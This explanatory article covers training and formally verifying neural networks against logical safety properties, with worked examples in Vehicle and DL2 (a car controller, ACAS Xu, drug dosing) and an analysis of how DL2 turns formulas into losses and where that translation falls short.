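# Training neural networks to satisfy logical safety properties: Vehicle, DL2, Logic Tensor Networks and probabilistic reasoning engines

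## What it means for a network to satisfy a safety property

Property-driven training trains a neural network on a logical statement about its behaviour as well as on data. The statement might forbid an aircraft's collision-avoidance network from reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is flying straight at it, or require an image classifier to keep its answer when a few pixels change slightly. Ordinary training ensures neither, because it rewards only good answers on the examples in a data set. Engineers building networks for cars, drones or aircraft can write the requirement in logic, train the network towards it, and then check by search or mathematical proof whether the network meets it. Related methods build the requirement into the network's last layer, or pass the network's outputs to a separate program that reasons with logical rules.

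### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Vehicle is a language for stating requirements on networks, and its *Introduction* uses a digit classifier as an example. In that classifier, each connection multiplies its signal by a number called a weight, and each unit adds up the signals it receives. Training sets the weights automatically.

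Training measures error with a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. The loss that measures error on the data is called the task loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

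Suppose, for example, that a network has one weight w and returns 2w, the desired output is 6, and the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. Moving w downhill by one tenth of the slope's size raises w to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.64. Training a real network repeats this step, adjusting thousands or billions of weights at once.

### The general form of a property

A property is a logical statement about a network's behaviour. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, work with statements of this form:

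for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P describes an input region and Q is a condition on the output. "For all x" means that the condition must hold for every input in the region, including inputs that appear in no data set. A single counterexample, an input for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false, refutes the property.

Robustness is the most widely studied case. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to see can change an accurate classifier's answer. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness* gives the example of a network that recognises a handwritten 0 with high confidence but classifies it as a 5 after such a change. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness around a data point x̂ as the requirement that if x lies within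 a distance ε of x̂, then f(x) lies within a distance δ of f(x̂). When distance is measured as the largest change in any one pixel, the input region is a small box centred on the image. A common variant requires only that the label stay the same throughout the box. The two versions are not interchangeable, and Flinkow and colleagues warn that training for one kind of robustness does not necessarily produce another.

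An engineer would like the classifier to behave well on every image that could plausibly occur, but no formula describes that set. The usual practice is to draw a small region, such as the box, around each known image and hope that new images fall inside one of these regions.

Controllers that work from sensor readings allow a more direct approach, because distances and speeds have physical meaning and a rule can cover a whole range of values. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Guy Katz and colleagues made into a verification challenge in 2017. Each of its 45 networks takes five measurements (the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and both speeds) and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice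 with the lowest score. Property 3 of the benchmark applies when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score.

The Vehicle tutorial defines "directly ahead" as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 and an angle between −0.06 and 0.06 radians. It defines "approaching" as a heading of at least 3.10 radians, an own speed of at least 980 and an intruder speed of at least 960. The tutorial labels the distances in metres, while Flinkow and colleagues use feet for the same benchmark. In the tutorial, a verifier run on one of the 45 networks found that the property failed. In the counterexample, the intruder was at a distance of 1,799.99 and an angle of 0.057, with both speeds at their lower limits. Its heading was 3.099997, slightly below the stated limit, presumably because of rounding.

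Property 3 forbids one piece of advice and allows any of the other four. Flinkow and colleagues regard this as typical of controllers, where engineers want to rule out unsafe actions without prescribing the manoeuvre in every situation. The output condition is then an "or" of several alternatives, which a single correct answer in a training set cannot express.

### The car controller

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) adapts a smaller example from a problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road of width 6 while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. At each step, a neural network controller takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car should never leave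 the road.

The property of the controller that secures this is:

for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, the sum s = controller(x, y) + 2x − y lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25

The sum is the car's predicted next position. If the car moved from y to x in the last step and keeps moving in the same way, it will next be at x + (x − y), or 2x − y, and the controller's correction is added to that. With readings x = 2 and y = 1, for instance, the car is drifting outwards and would reach 3, the edge of the road, without a correction. To satisfy the property, the controller must then output a correction between −4.25 and −1.75.

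The prediction can be wrong for two reasons, and the model's update equations bound both. Write p and q for the true current and previous positions, so that x = p + e and y = q + e′, with both sensor errors at most 0.25 in size. Let d be the shift in wind speed. Then:

next position = 2p − q + controller(x, y) + d = s − 2e + e′ + d

The sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the wind at most 1. Since the absolute value of s is less than 1.25, the car's next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre line, which is half the width of the road. The next reading adds at most 0.25 of sensor error, so its absolute value stays below 3.25. This is within the region where the property applies, so the argument repeats for the following step. A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air therefore stays on the road as long as the wind and the sensor errors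 stay within their limits. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this induction in Agda, a program that checks each step of a formal proof.

Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the car uses only this property of the network, so it holds for any controller that satisfies the property. The formula controller(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies it with s = 0 everywhere, so the task doesn't require a neural network. They call the scenario a toy, chosen because it fits in a paper; a real car would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

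### Why data does not secure a property

A safety property covers infinitely many inputs, so no finite data set can include them all. Even a million recorded pairs of sensor readings would leave gaps where the task loss does not constrain the controller's output. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property covers inputs that are not in the data.

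Flinkow and colleagues used standard training to fit a small network to the MNIST handwritten digits, and it classified 99.30% of the test images correctly. They then tested whether its outputs changed by at most 0.05 when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.3. At a random point in the box of allowed inputs around each test image, the condition held for 85.64% of the images. They also searched each box for a counterexample with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient to look for the worst input, and the search found no counterexample for only 0.49% of the images. Random testing alone would have made the network look far more robust than it was. The test is severe, since a change of 0.3 is large and a score can change by more than 0.05 without altering the label, but the gap between 99.30% and 0.49% shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the property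 holds.

Ordinarily trained networks also violate properties over sensor ranges. In the same work, an ordinarily trained controller for a gliding drone had an average error of about 3% of its output range. One property required a moderate output whenever the drone was close to its intended path and at a suitable pitch angle. The property held at 23.44% of random test points and at none of the points the search selected.

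Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* reports a test that used a verifier to prove robustness for a deliberately small classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The test covered 500 images at four increasing box sizes. At the smallest size, the verifier proved robustness for 413 images (82.6%). The count then fell to 149 (29.8%), 19 (3.8%) and finally zero. Some decline is inevitable, because a network that is robust in a large box is also robust in every smaller box inside it. The speed of the decline is a problem because larger boxes make it more likely that a new image falls within a region the proof covers.

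These percentages count proofs, and an image without a proof does not always have a counterexample. According to *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses, can return a guarantee, a counterexample, or no conclusion, for example because time ran out. Marabou always reached a conclusion on the paper's very small networks, which had one layer of ten units, but it may not do so on larger ones.

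### Training towards a property and proving it

Training towards a property changes the weights so that violations become rarer or smaller. It uses a finite number of inputs and usually stops with a loss that is low but not zero. Daggitt and colleagues state that such training does not guarantee the property, and that obtaining a guarantee from it remains an open problem. A proof covers the entire input region but does not change the network. It holds only for one fixed set of weights, so it no longer applies after retraining.

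Training and verification depend on each other. A verifier cannot prove a false property, and a network often violates the property after ordinary training. Training has to make the property true, or nearly true, before a proof is worth attempting.

The attack pass rate is the share of test cases for which a search such as PGD finds no counterexample, such as the 0.49% for MNIST. The verified rate is the share for which a verifier proves that no counterexample exists, such as the 82.6% for Fashion-MNIST. For the same network, property and test cases, the verified rate cannot exceed the attack pass rate, because a search cannot find a counterexample that a proof has ruled out. The difference between the two rates is the share of cases with neither a counterexample nor a proof.

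### Where logic can act

A logical property can be built into the training loss, as in Vehicle, DL2 and Logic Tensor Networks. A true-or-false statement has no useful slope, so the tool first turns the property into a number, the logical loss, which falls as the property comes closer to being satisfied. For the car, this number could measure how far s lies outside its permitted band. Training then lowers the logical loss together with the task loss. This approach suits a wide range of properties, but the trained network still has to be checked.

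A second option is to enforce the property in the output layer. The car's controller could end in a step that moves any proposed correction to a value strictly between −1.25 − 2x + y and 1.25 − 2x + y. The property would then hold for every pair of readings, whatever the weights. Flinkow and colleagues cite CCN+ and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer as designs of this type. Robustness is harder to enforce this way because it compares outputs on different inputs, while such a layer handles one output at a time.

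Finally, a program can apply logic to the network's outputs. DeepProbLog and Scallop treat these outputs as probabilities and use them to compute the probability of a conclusion. For example, given a network's predictions for two handwritten digits, the program can compute the probability that they add up to seven. The program applies the rules of addition exactly, but it still starts from a wrong premise if the network misreads a digit.

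Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez proposed Logic Tensor Networks in 2016. In 2018 researchers at KU Leuven introduced DeepProbLog, and Xu and colleagues published semantic loss, one of the first translations of simple logical formulas into a loss. In 2019 a group at ETH Zurich published DL2, which extended the idea to part of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania introduced Scallop in 2021. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), presented at a workshop on 1 August 2022, described a language developed by researchers from Heriot-Watt University and the universities of Strathclyde and Birmingham. *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) explained the language to users.

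## Writing the property down, with Vehicle as the main example

Training libraries, verifiers and proof assistants such as Agda read properties in different formats, so an engineer who uses all three normally writes the same property three times and judges by eye whether the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues designed Vehicle so that one specification, written in the units of the problem, would serve all three.

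Verifiers' own formats are hard to write by hand. The standard one, VNN-LIB, lists inequalities over the inputs and outputs of a single network. Robustness around one image takes one line of mathematics, but Cordeiro and colleagues say the VNN-LIB version takes a couple of thousand lines, because the format treats every pixel as a separate variable. The writer must also negate the property, because a verifier looks for inputs that satisfy the file, and those inputs must be counterexamples to the property.

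### The car controller in Vehicle

Slightly simplified and in the current syntax, the specification that Daggitt and colleagues wrote for the car controller is:

```
type Input  = Tensor Real [2]     -- two sensor readings, in metres
type Output = Tensor Real [1]     -- one change in sideways velocity

current  = 0                      -- where each number sits in its list
previous = 1
velocity = 0

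@network
controller : Input -> Output      -- the weights come later, in a file

normalise : Input -> Input        -- turns -4 to 4 into 0 to 1
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

safeInput : Input -> Bool         -- the input region
safeInput x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

safeOutput : Input -> Bool        -- the condition on the output
safeOutput x =
  let y = controller (normalise x) ! velocity in      -- correction
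  let s = y + 2 * (x ! current) - (x ! previous) in   -- next position
  -1.25 < s < 1.25                -- the permitted band

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

A tensor is a list or grid of numbers, and `x ! current` picks out the current reading from the list x. The `@network` line gives only the controller's type, which is a function that takes two numbers and returns one. The user supplies the trained network when running Vehicle, so the same specification works for any controller of that type.

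The last line has the general form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", with `safeInput` as P and `safeOutput` as Q. The specification uses `forall` in two ways. In `safeInput`, it covers the two positions in the list, so the compiler can replace it with two conditions joined by "and". In `safe`, it covers every possible pair of readings, and no finite list of conditions can replace it.

### The embedding gap

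The function `normalise` rescales the inputs because networks train best on small, similarly scaled numbers. The car's network receives (x + 4)/8 instead of the reading x in metres, so the region from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625.

The output condition changes too. Let a and b be the rescaled current and previous readings. The original readings are then 8a − 4 and 8b − 4, and twice the current reading minus the previous one is 16a − 8b − 4. Substituting this into the property gives:

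for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625, the sum network(a, b) + 16a − 8b lies strictly between 2.75 and 5.25

This is the statement a verifier has to check, but a road engineer would struggle to recognise it as a rule about staying on a road six metres wide. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to link the two statements. The ACAS Xu specification, for example, subtracts an average from each input and divides by the input's range, so a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 becomes roughly −0.3035 to −0.2986. Vehicle does this conversion automatically and translates any counterexample back into the original units.

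Some inputs are discrete, and Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 and 1. Verifiers commonly let such an input take any value between 0 and 1, because checking each case separately quickly requires a lot of computation. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

Leaving `normalise` out of the specification would also produce a property about the wrong function. The type checker would not report the error, because readings in metres and rescaled readings have the same type. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, print a version of the car specification without `normalise`, which is correct only if the network takes its readings in metres.

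### Linking the network to the whole system

A proof that the car stays on the road has to combine facts about the network with facts about the car, the wind and the sensor. Write f for the network, e for the step that rescales its inputs, u for the step that converts its outputs back, and s for the rest of the system. For the car, u changes nothing. The complete controller is u∘f∘e, meaning that e acts first, then f, then u. Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three lemmas:

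- System lemma: for every controller h, if h satisfies the property in metres, the system s(h) is safe.
- Embedding lemma: for every network g, if g satisfies the rescaled property, the controller u∘g∘e satisfies the property in metres.
- Network lemma: the trained network f satisfies the rescaled property.

Together, the system lemma and the network lemma prove that s(u∘f∘e) is safe. For the car, the system lemma is the induction described earlier. It contains no neural network, so a person can prove it in a proof assistant. The network lemma suits a verifier, which can handle networks with far more weights than a proof assistant.

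Neither tool suits the embedding lemma. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary rescaling code, and anyone using a proof assistant would have to write out the rescaled property, which for an image classifier may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Vehicle instead derives the rescaled property from the readable one and from functions such as `normalise`.

The engineer still has to find a property of the network that is strong enough for the system lemma. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues do this for a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network reads the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, however long treatment lasts. They assume that the interval between doses is at least the time a dose takes to reach its peak. The drug already in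 the blood can then only decline, so a condition on each single decision is enough:

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose alone ≤ safe limit

The peak comes at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This number may be irrational, which Vehicle cannot represent exactly. The specification therefore uses upper and lower bounds that overestimate the peak, and these bounds were proved correct in Rocq, another proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to train a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and Marabou proved that the network satisfies the property. The property rules out overdoses and negative doses, but a network that always gave a dose of zero would also satisfy it, so only the task loss trains the network to treat the patient.

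### One specification, several outputs

For training, Vehicle turns each `@property` into a function that takes a network and returns a logical loss. According to Vehicle's *Training with a specification*, this function runs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and the user adds its output to the task loss with a chosen weight. For verification, Vehicle produces queries for Marabou. For a proof about the whole system, it exports the property to a proof assistant, which treats the network as an unknown function assumed to satisfy the property.

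In 2025 Vehicle could export only to Agda, but the 2026 version also supports Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Its developers kept the language separate from all four because proof assistants cannot practically represent a realistic network. PyTorch has about 3,500 kinds of operation, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside proof assistants supported three. The proof assistant therefore has to rely on Vehicle and the verifier being correct. For example, the Rocq export described in Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* accepts a stored result as long as the recorded files have not changed.

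In the two 2026 case studies, Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle's logical loss to train the drug-dosing network but not the car's controller. The car study therefore illustrates specification, verification and proof, but provides no evidence about property-driven training.

### What the type checker does

Vehicle checks the types in a specification before compiling it. A tensor's type includes its size, so the checker rejects `x ! 2` when `x` is the car's input, which has only positions 0 and 1. Without this check, an invalid position might go unnoticed until the program ran.

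The checker then runs again for each kind of output. It replaces every type with an unknown and solves for the unknowns under rules that track something other than size. For training, the rules track which parts of the formula can have a slope. For verification, they track whether each expression is linear, because Marabou accepts only sums in which every variable has a fixed multiplier. The verification rules also detect mixed quantifiers, as in "for every x there exists a y". If a specification multiplies two variable inputs, Vehicle reports an error and explains which part caused it. This helps when a specification runs to more than 300 lines.

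For a proof assistant, the rules separate conditions the assistant can compute from those it can only state. For example, it can compute whether a given number is at most zero, but not whether every input to a network is safe, because it does not contain the network. If a specification uses the same helper function in both kinds of condition, Vehicle generates two versions of the function.

Type checking catches specifications that a given tool can't interpret, but not a wrong number, a missing safety condition or, as with `normalise`, a quantity in the wrong units.

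### Whether the loss and the queries agree

Translating a property separately into a loss function and a verifier query can produce two different properties. For example, if the loss for the car left out the factor of 2 before the current reading, training could reduce the loss to zero while the verifier still found counterexamples. To exclude such errors, Daggitt and colleagues defined the mathematical meaning of Vehicle's core language, its loss functions and its verifier queries. They then proved in Agda that both translations are sound and that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense", so users train towards the same property that the verifier checks.

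These proofs do not cover the export to proof assistants, and they do not show that training will succeed. The June 2026 slides *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) list as open questions what soundness should mean for a differentiable logic and how such a logic should treat "for all" and "there exists".

Users can also write their own differentiable logic, but they have to check that it makes sense. Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* gives an example in which 0 means true and larger numbers mean worse violations. As printed, it scores "x equals y" as minus the distance between x and y. Two different numbers therefore score below 0, which is better than true, and gradient descent would push them further apart. Users who choose a built-in logic should state it explicitly, because the training documentation lists Vehicle's own logic as the default in one place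 and DL2 in another.

### What each language can express

The languages of Vehicle, DL2 and Logic Tensor Networks suit different kinds of statement. DL2 statements are comparisons between numbers, such as "this output is at most 0.1", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Logic Tensor Networks build statements from objects and predicates. A predicate is a statement about one or more objects that can be true or false, such as Smokes(a) or Friends(a, b), and a neural network can learn predicates from data.

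| | Vehicle | DL2 | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of real numbers | Built in | Built in | Through a predicate that returns a degree of truth |
| "For all" over a region | Yes | Yes, over simple regions such as boxes | Only through points sampled from the region |
| "For all" over data | Yes, over lists and data sets | Yes, over training examples | Yes, the normal use |
| Relations between objects | As functions of numbers | As comparisons of numbers | Built in |
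| Learned predicates | As a network score compared with a threshold | As a network score compared with a threshold | Built in |

The car's property is natural to express in Vehicle and DL2 because it compares numbers over a continuous region. A rule such as "if a smokes and a and b are friends, then b smokes" is natural to express in Logic Tensor Networks, which can learn all the predicates in the rule together. A Vehicle user could declare a network for each predicate and choose a threshold for its score, but would have to decide how to encode each person as numbers.

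Vehicle's language is also more flexible than DL2's, with support for reusable functions, "if" expressions and properties that involve several networks. However, a property written in Vehicle may still not work with every tool. According to Vehicle's *Quantifiers*, training fully supports quantifiers over infinite sets, while verification supports them only in part. CAISAR, a comparable language, connects to more verifiers than Vehicle but, in Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, does not support training.

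### Choosing the wrong property

A specification can be well typed and correctly translated and still ask for the wrong thing. Robustness is an example, because it has several formal versions. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four. Each covers every input x within a distance ε of a known input x̂:

- Classification robustness: the correct label has the highest score at x.
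- Strong classification robustness: the correct label's score at x exceeds a threshold η, such as 0.52.
- Standard robustness: the outputs at x and x̂ differ by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the outputs at x and x̂ differ by at most L times the distance between x and x̂.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because the distance between the inputs is at most ε. The reverse does not hold. If the output changes by 0.04 when the input moves by 0.001, the change is within a limit of δ = 0.05, but Lipschitz robustness fails for any L below 40. Strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, since only one label can have a probability above one half.

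Standard and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues consider an image that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image raises the confidence to 91%, the label stays the same but the output changes a lot, so only classification robustness holds. If the change instead lowers the confidence to 49% and the label becomes 9, the output barely changes, so only standard robustness holds.

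To find out whether these differences matter in practice, Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, with 30 hidden units, on images of clothing and of German traffic signs. They trained one network on the data alone and the others with a DL2 loss for one kind of robustness each, then used Marabou to check 200 test images from each collection. The verified rates, in per cent, were:

| Property checked | Data only | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
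|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing: classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Clothing: standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Clothing: Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Signs: classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Signs: standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Signs: Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training for standard robustness raised the verified rate for that property on clothing from 0.5% to 65.8%, but it did almost nothing to keep labels stable, leaving classification robustness at 2.0%. The limit of δ = 10 helps explain this, since a score can change by 10 and fall behind another label's score.

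Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one, and recommend training for Lipschitz robustness. Their results only partly support this. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz version limits the change in output to 1, a tenth of the standard version's limit, so some of its advantage may come from the stricter limit. Strong classification training helped very little, perhaps because these networks produced scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities, so a label could score above 0.52 without having the highest score.

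The available tools can also lead an engineer to specify a different property. Casadio and colleagues excluded classification robustness from DL2 training because the operation that picks the highest-scoring label has no useful gradient. The Vehicle specification for digit images avoids that operation by requiring the correct label's score to exceed each of the others. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) defines Lipschitz robustness for a drone's controller but uses Vehicle to check a weaker property, close to standard robustness. A counterexample to the weaker property also refutes Lipschitz robustness, but a proof of the weaker property does not establish it.

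A property can contradict itself. Suppose two training images with different labels are so similar that the regions around them overlap. Classification robustness then requires two different labels for every image in the overlap, so no network can satisfy it. Casadio and colleagues also warn against comparing the network's output with the correct label when the aim is only to keep that output steady. The loss would penalise a network that is steady but wrong, so the weight on the logical loss would no longer control only robustness.

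For many tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian in a picture or summarising a text accurately, nobody can write the property that matters as a formula. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method needs a domain with a suitable specification and does not easily apply to computer vision or language. The applications Daggitt listed in June 2026 were a drone controller, a drug-delivery system and the robustness of a network intrusion detector.

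## Translating the property into a loss with DL2

Casadio and colleagues trained their robust networks with a loss from DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic"). Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) presented DL2 as a system for training a network towards a logical condition and for searching a trained network for inputs that meet one. Both uses rely on the same translation of a formula into a number that is zero when the formula holds and positive when it fails.

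### The translation rules

DL2 formulas compare terms. A term is any number computed from the inputs and the weights, such as a constant, a label's score or the distance between two images, as long as it has a slope almost everywhere. Comparisons use ≤, <, = or ≠. With L(φ) standing for the logical loss of a formula φ, the rules are:

| Formula | Logical loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
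| t ≠ t′ | ξ · [t = t′] |
| t = t′ | L(t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t) |
| t < t′ | L(t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′) |
| φ and ψ | L(φ) + L(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | L(φ) · L(ψ) |

The first rule gives the size of the violation. For example, if t should be at most 5 and is 7, the loss is 2. In the second rule, the square brackets denote an indicator that is 1 if the two terms are equal and 0 otherwise. Fischer and colleagues set the positive constant ξ to 1 and found that its value made little difference. The rule for equality simplifies to the distance between t and t′.

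Negation has no rule of its own. DL2 pushes each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, and then replaces the comparison with its opposite:

- not (φ and ψ) becomes (not φ) or (not ψ)
- not (φ or ψ) becomes (not φ) and (not ψ)
- not (t ≤ t′) becomes t′ < t, and not (t < t′) becomes t′ ≤ t
- not (t = t′) becomes t ≠ t′, and the reverse
- not (not φ) becomes φ

An implication "if φ then ψ" is shorthand for "(not φ) or ψ", so its loss is L(not φ) · L(ψ).

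Fischer and colleagues illustrate the benefit of addition by comparing DL2 with Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system whose values lie between 0 and 1. For the condition that two numbers a and b both equal 1, that system computes max(a + b − 1, 0). At a = b = 0.2 the gradient of this function is zero, so gradient descent cannot improve a or b even though the condition fails. DL2's loss at the same point is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and it falls as either number rises toward 1.

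### Why zero loss means that the formula holds

Theorem 1 of the DL2 paper states that L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ holds. The proof starts with the comparisons and then covers the formulas built from them. The value max(t − t′, 0) is zero exactly when t ≤ t′, and the indicator is zero exactly when the terms differ. No loss is negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, which matches "and". A product is zero only if at least one factor is zero, which matches "or". The remaining rules replace a formula with a logically equivalent one, so they preserve the result.

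The theorem applies to one choice of inputs and weights at a time, so a zero loss at one pair of sensor readings does not show that the property holds at any other pair. To train towards a "for all" property, DL2 therefore has to search the input region for points where the property fails.

### The car controller as a loss

For the car controller, take the readings x = 1 and y = 0.5. The predicted next position is then s = controller(1, 0.5) + 1.5, and the property requires s to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. This is an "and" of two comparisons. Away from the two end points, its loss is:

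max(−1.25 − s, 0) + max(s − 1.25, 0)

If the controller returns −0.1, then s = 1.4. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.15, so the loss is 0.15. This loss rises one-for-one with the controller's output, so gradient descent changes the weights to lower the output. If the controller returns −0.5, then s = 1.0. Both terms and their slopes are 0, so at this pair of readings only the task loss affects the weights.

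### Weaknesses of the translation

The loss stays at zero once the property holds, so it creates no safety margin. An output of −0.26 gives s = 1.24, just inside the band, and has the same loss as an output of −1.5, which puts the car on the centre line. The logical loss doesn't move s away from the edge, so a slightly different reading might push it over. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, suspect that this is one reason why DL2 did worse in their tests than two logics whose values keep falling after a condition is met. They add that a search for violations also needs a slope where the property holds. The original DL2 search has one because it minimises the loss of the negated property, which is positive there. An engineer can add a margin by training towards a narrower band, such as −1 to 1, but has to choose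 its width.

Strict inequalities and "not equal" depend on the indicator, which has no usable gradient. At exactly s = 1.25, the car's loss is 1, while at s = 1.26, a worse violation, it is only 0.01. A computed value rarely lands exactly on the boundary, so in practice "<" and "≤" train the network the same way. The lack of a gradient is more serious when a condition such as "the output is not 0" stands alone, because the loss at 0 does not show which way to move the output.

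Because DL2 translates "and" as addition, repeating a condition doubles its weight. If the car's specification lists "s < 1.25" twice, the loss at s = 1.4 rises from 0.15 to 0.30, although the specification means the same thing. Logicians call an "and" that ignores repetition idempotent, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of this property among DL2's shortcomings. The balance between the logical loss and the task loss therefore depends partly on how the engineer phrases the specification. The advantage of addition is that every violated condition gets its own gradient, whereas a loss equal to the largest violation would ignore the others.

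Multiplying the losses of alternatives makes the result depend heavily on the scale of the scores. Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires at least one of four other pieces of advice to score lower than "clear of conflict". If all four score 0.1 higher, the loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the advice unchanged but raises the loss to 1. When the alternatives measure different things, such as a distance and a speed, the product has no physical meaning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* that such a product may no longer reasonably measure how well a condition is met.

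The car example shows how badly this can distort the loss when the input region is part of the formula. Translated literally, "if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then s is in the band" is an "or" of five alternatives: x is too low, x is too high, y is too low, y is too high, or s is in the band. At x = 1, y = 0.5 and s = 1.4, the loss is 4.25 × 2.25 × 3.75 × 2.75 × 0.15, or about 14.8 instead of 0.15. For readings close to the edge of the region, one factor is nearly zero, so the same violation adds almost nothing to the loss. The solution is to keep the region out of the loss and use it only to limit which inputs the search may try, as Fischer and colleagues do for boxes and other simple shapes.

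Li and colleagues also criticise the product because its slope can be zero at points where the formula is false. In their example, "v = 1 or v = 2 or v = 3", they place these points at 1.5 and 2.5, but the correct values are about 1.42 and 2.58. This objection is weaker, because both points are peaks of the loss and gradient descent gets stuck only if it starts on one.

Their experiment with implications is more damaging. They removed the labels of all the sixes from the MNIST training set and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6. Training with DL2 raised the share of sixes for which the rule held from 27.4% to 91.3%, yet the network did not recognise a single 6. It had stopped classifying the upside-down images as nines, which makes the "if" part false and the rule true. This satisfies the loss because the loss is a product, which is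 zero when either factor is zero. Networks trained with semantic loss and DeepProbLog did not recognise any sixes in this test either.

### What a small positive loss means

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that Theorem 1 is of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. They also point out that it does not explain why lowering the loss makes the property hold more often in experiments. The first point is overstated for a single input, since the car's loss is exactly zero at an output of −0.5, but it is fair for the average over many inputs, which is what training minimises. An average loss of 0.001 over 1,000 pairs of readings could mean that the car's predicted position is outside the band by 0.001 at every pair, so the property always fails, or by 1 at a single pair, so the property holds for the other 99.9%.

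Positive losses are also unreliable for comparing formulas. If φ has a loss of 0.15 and ψ a loss of 10, then "φ or ψ" has a loss of 1.5. That is ten times the loss of φ, even though "φ or ψ" is easier to satisfy, since anything that satisfies φ satisfies it too. Li and colleagues call the missing property monotonicity and consider it important because training rarely satisfies a condition completely. For a different logic, Capucci and colleagues prove a theorem that gives positive losses a logical meaning as well.

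### Querying a trained network

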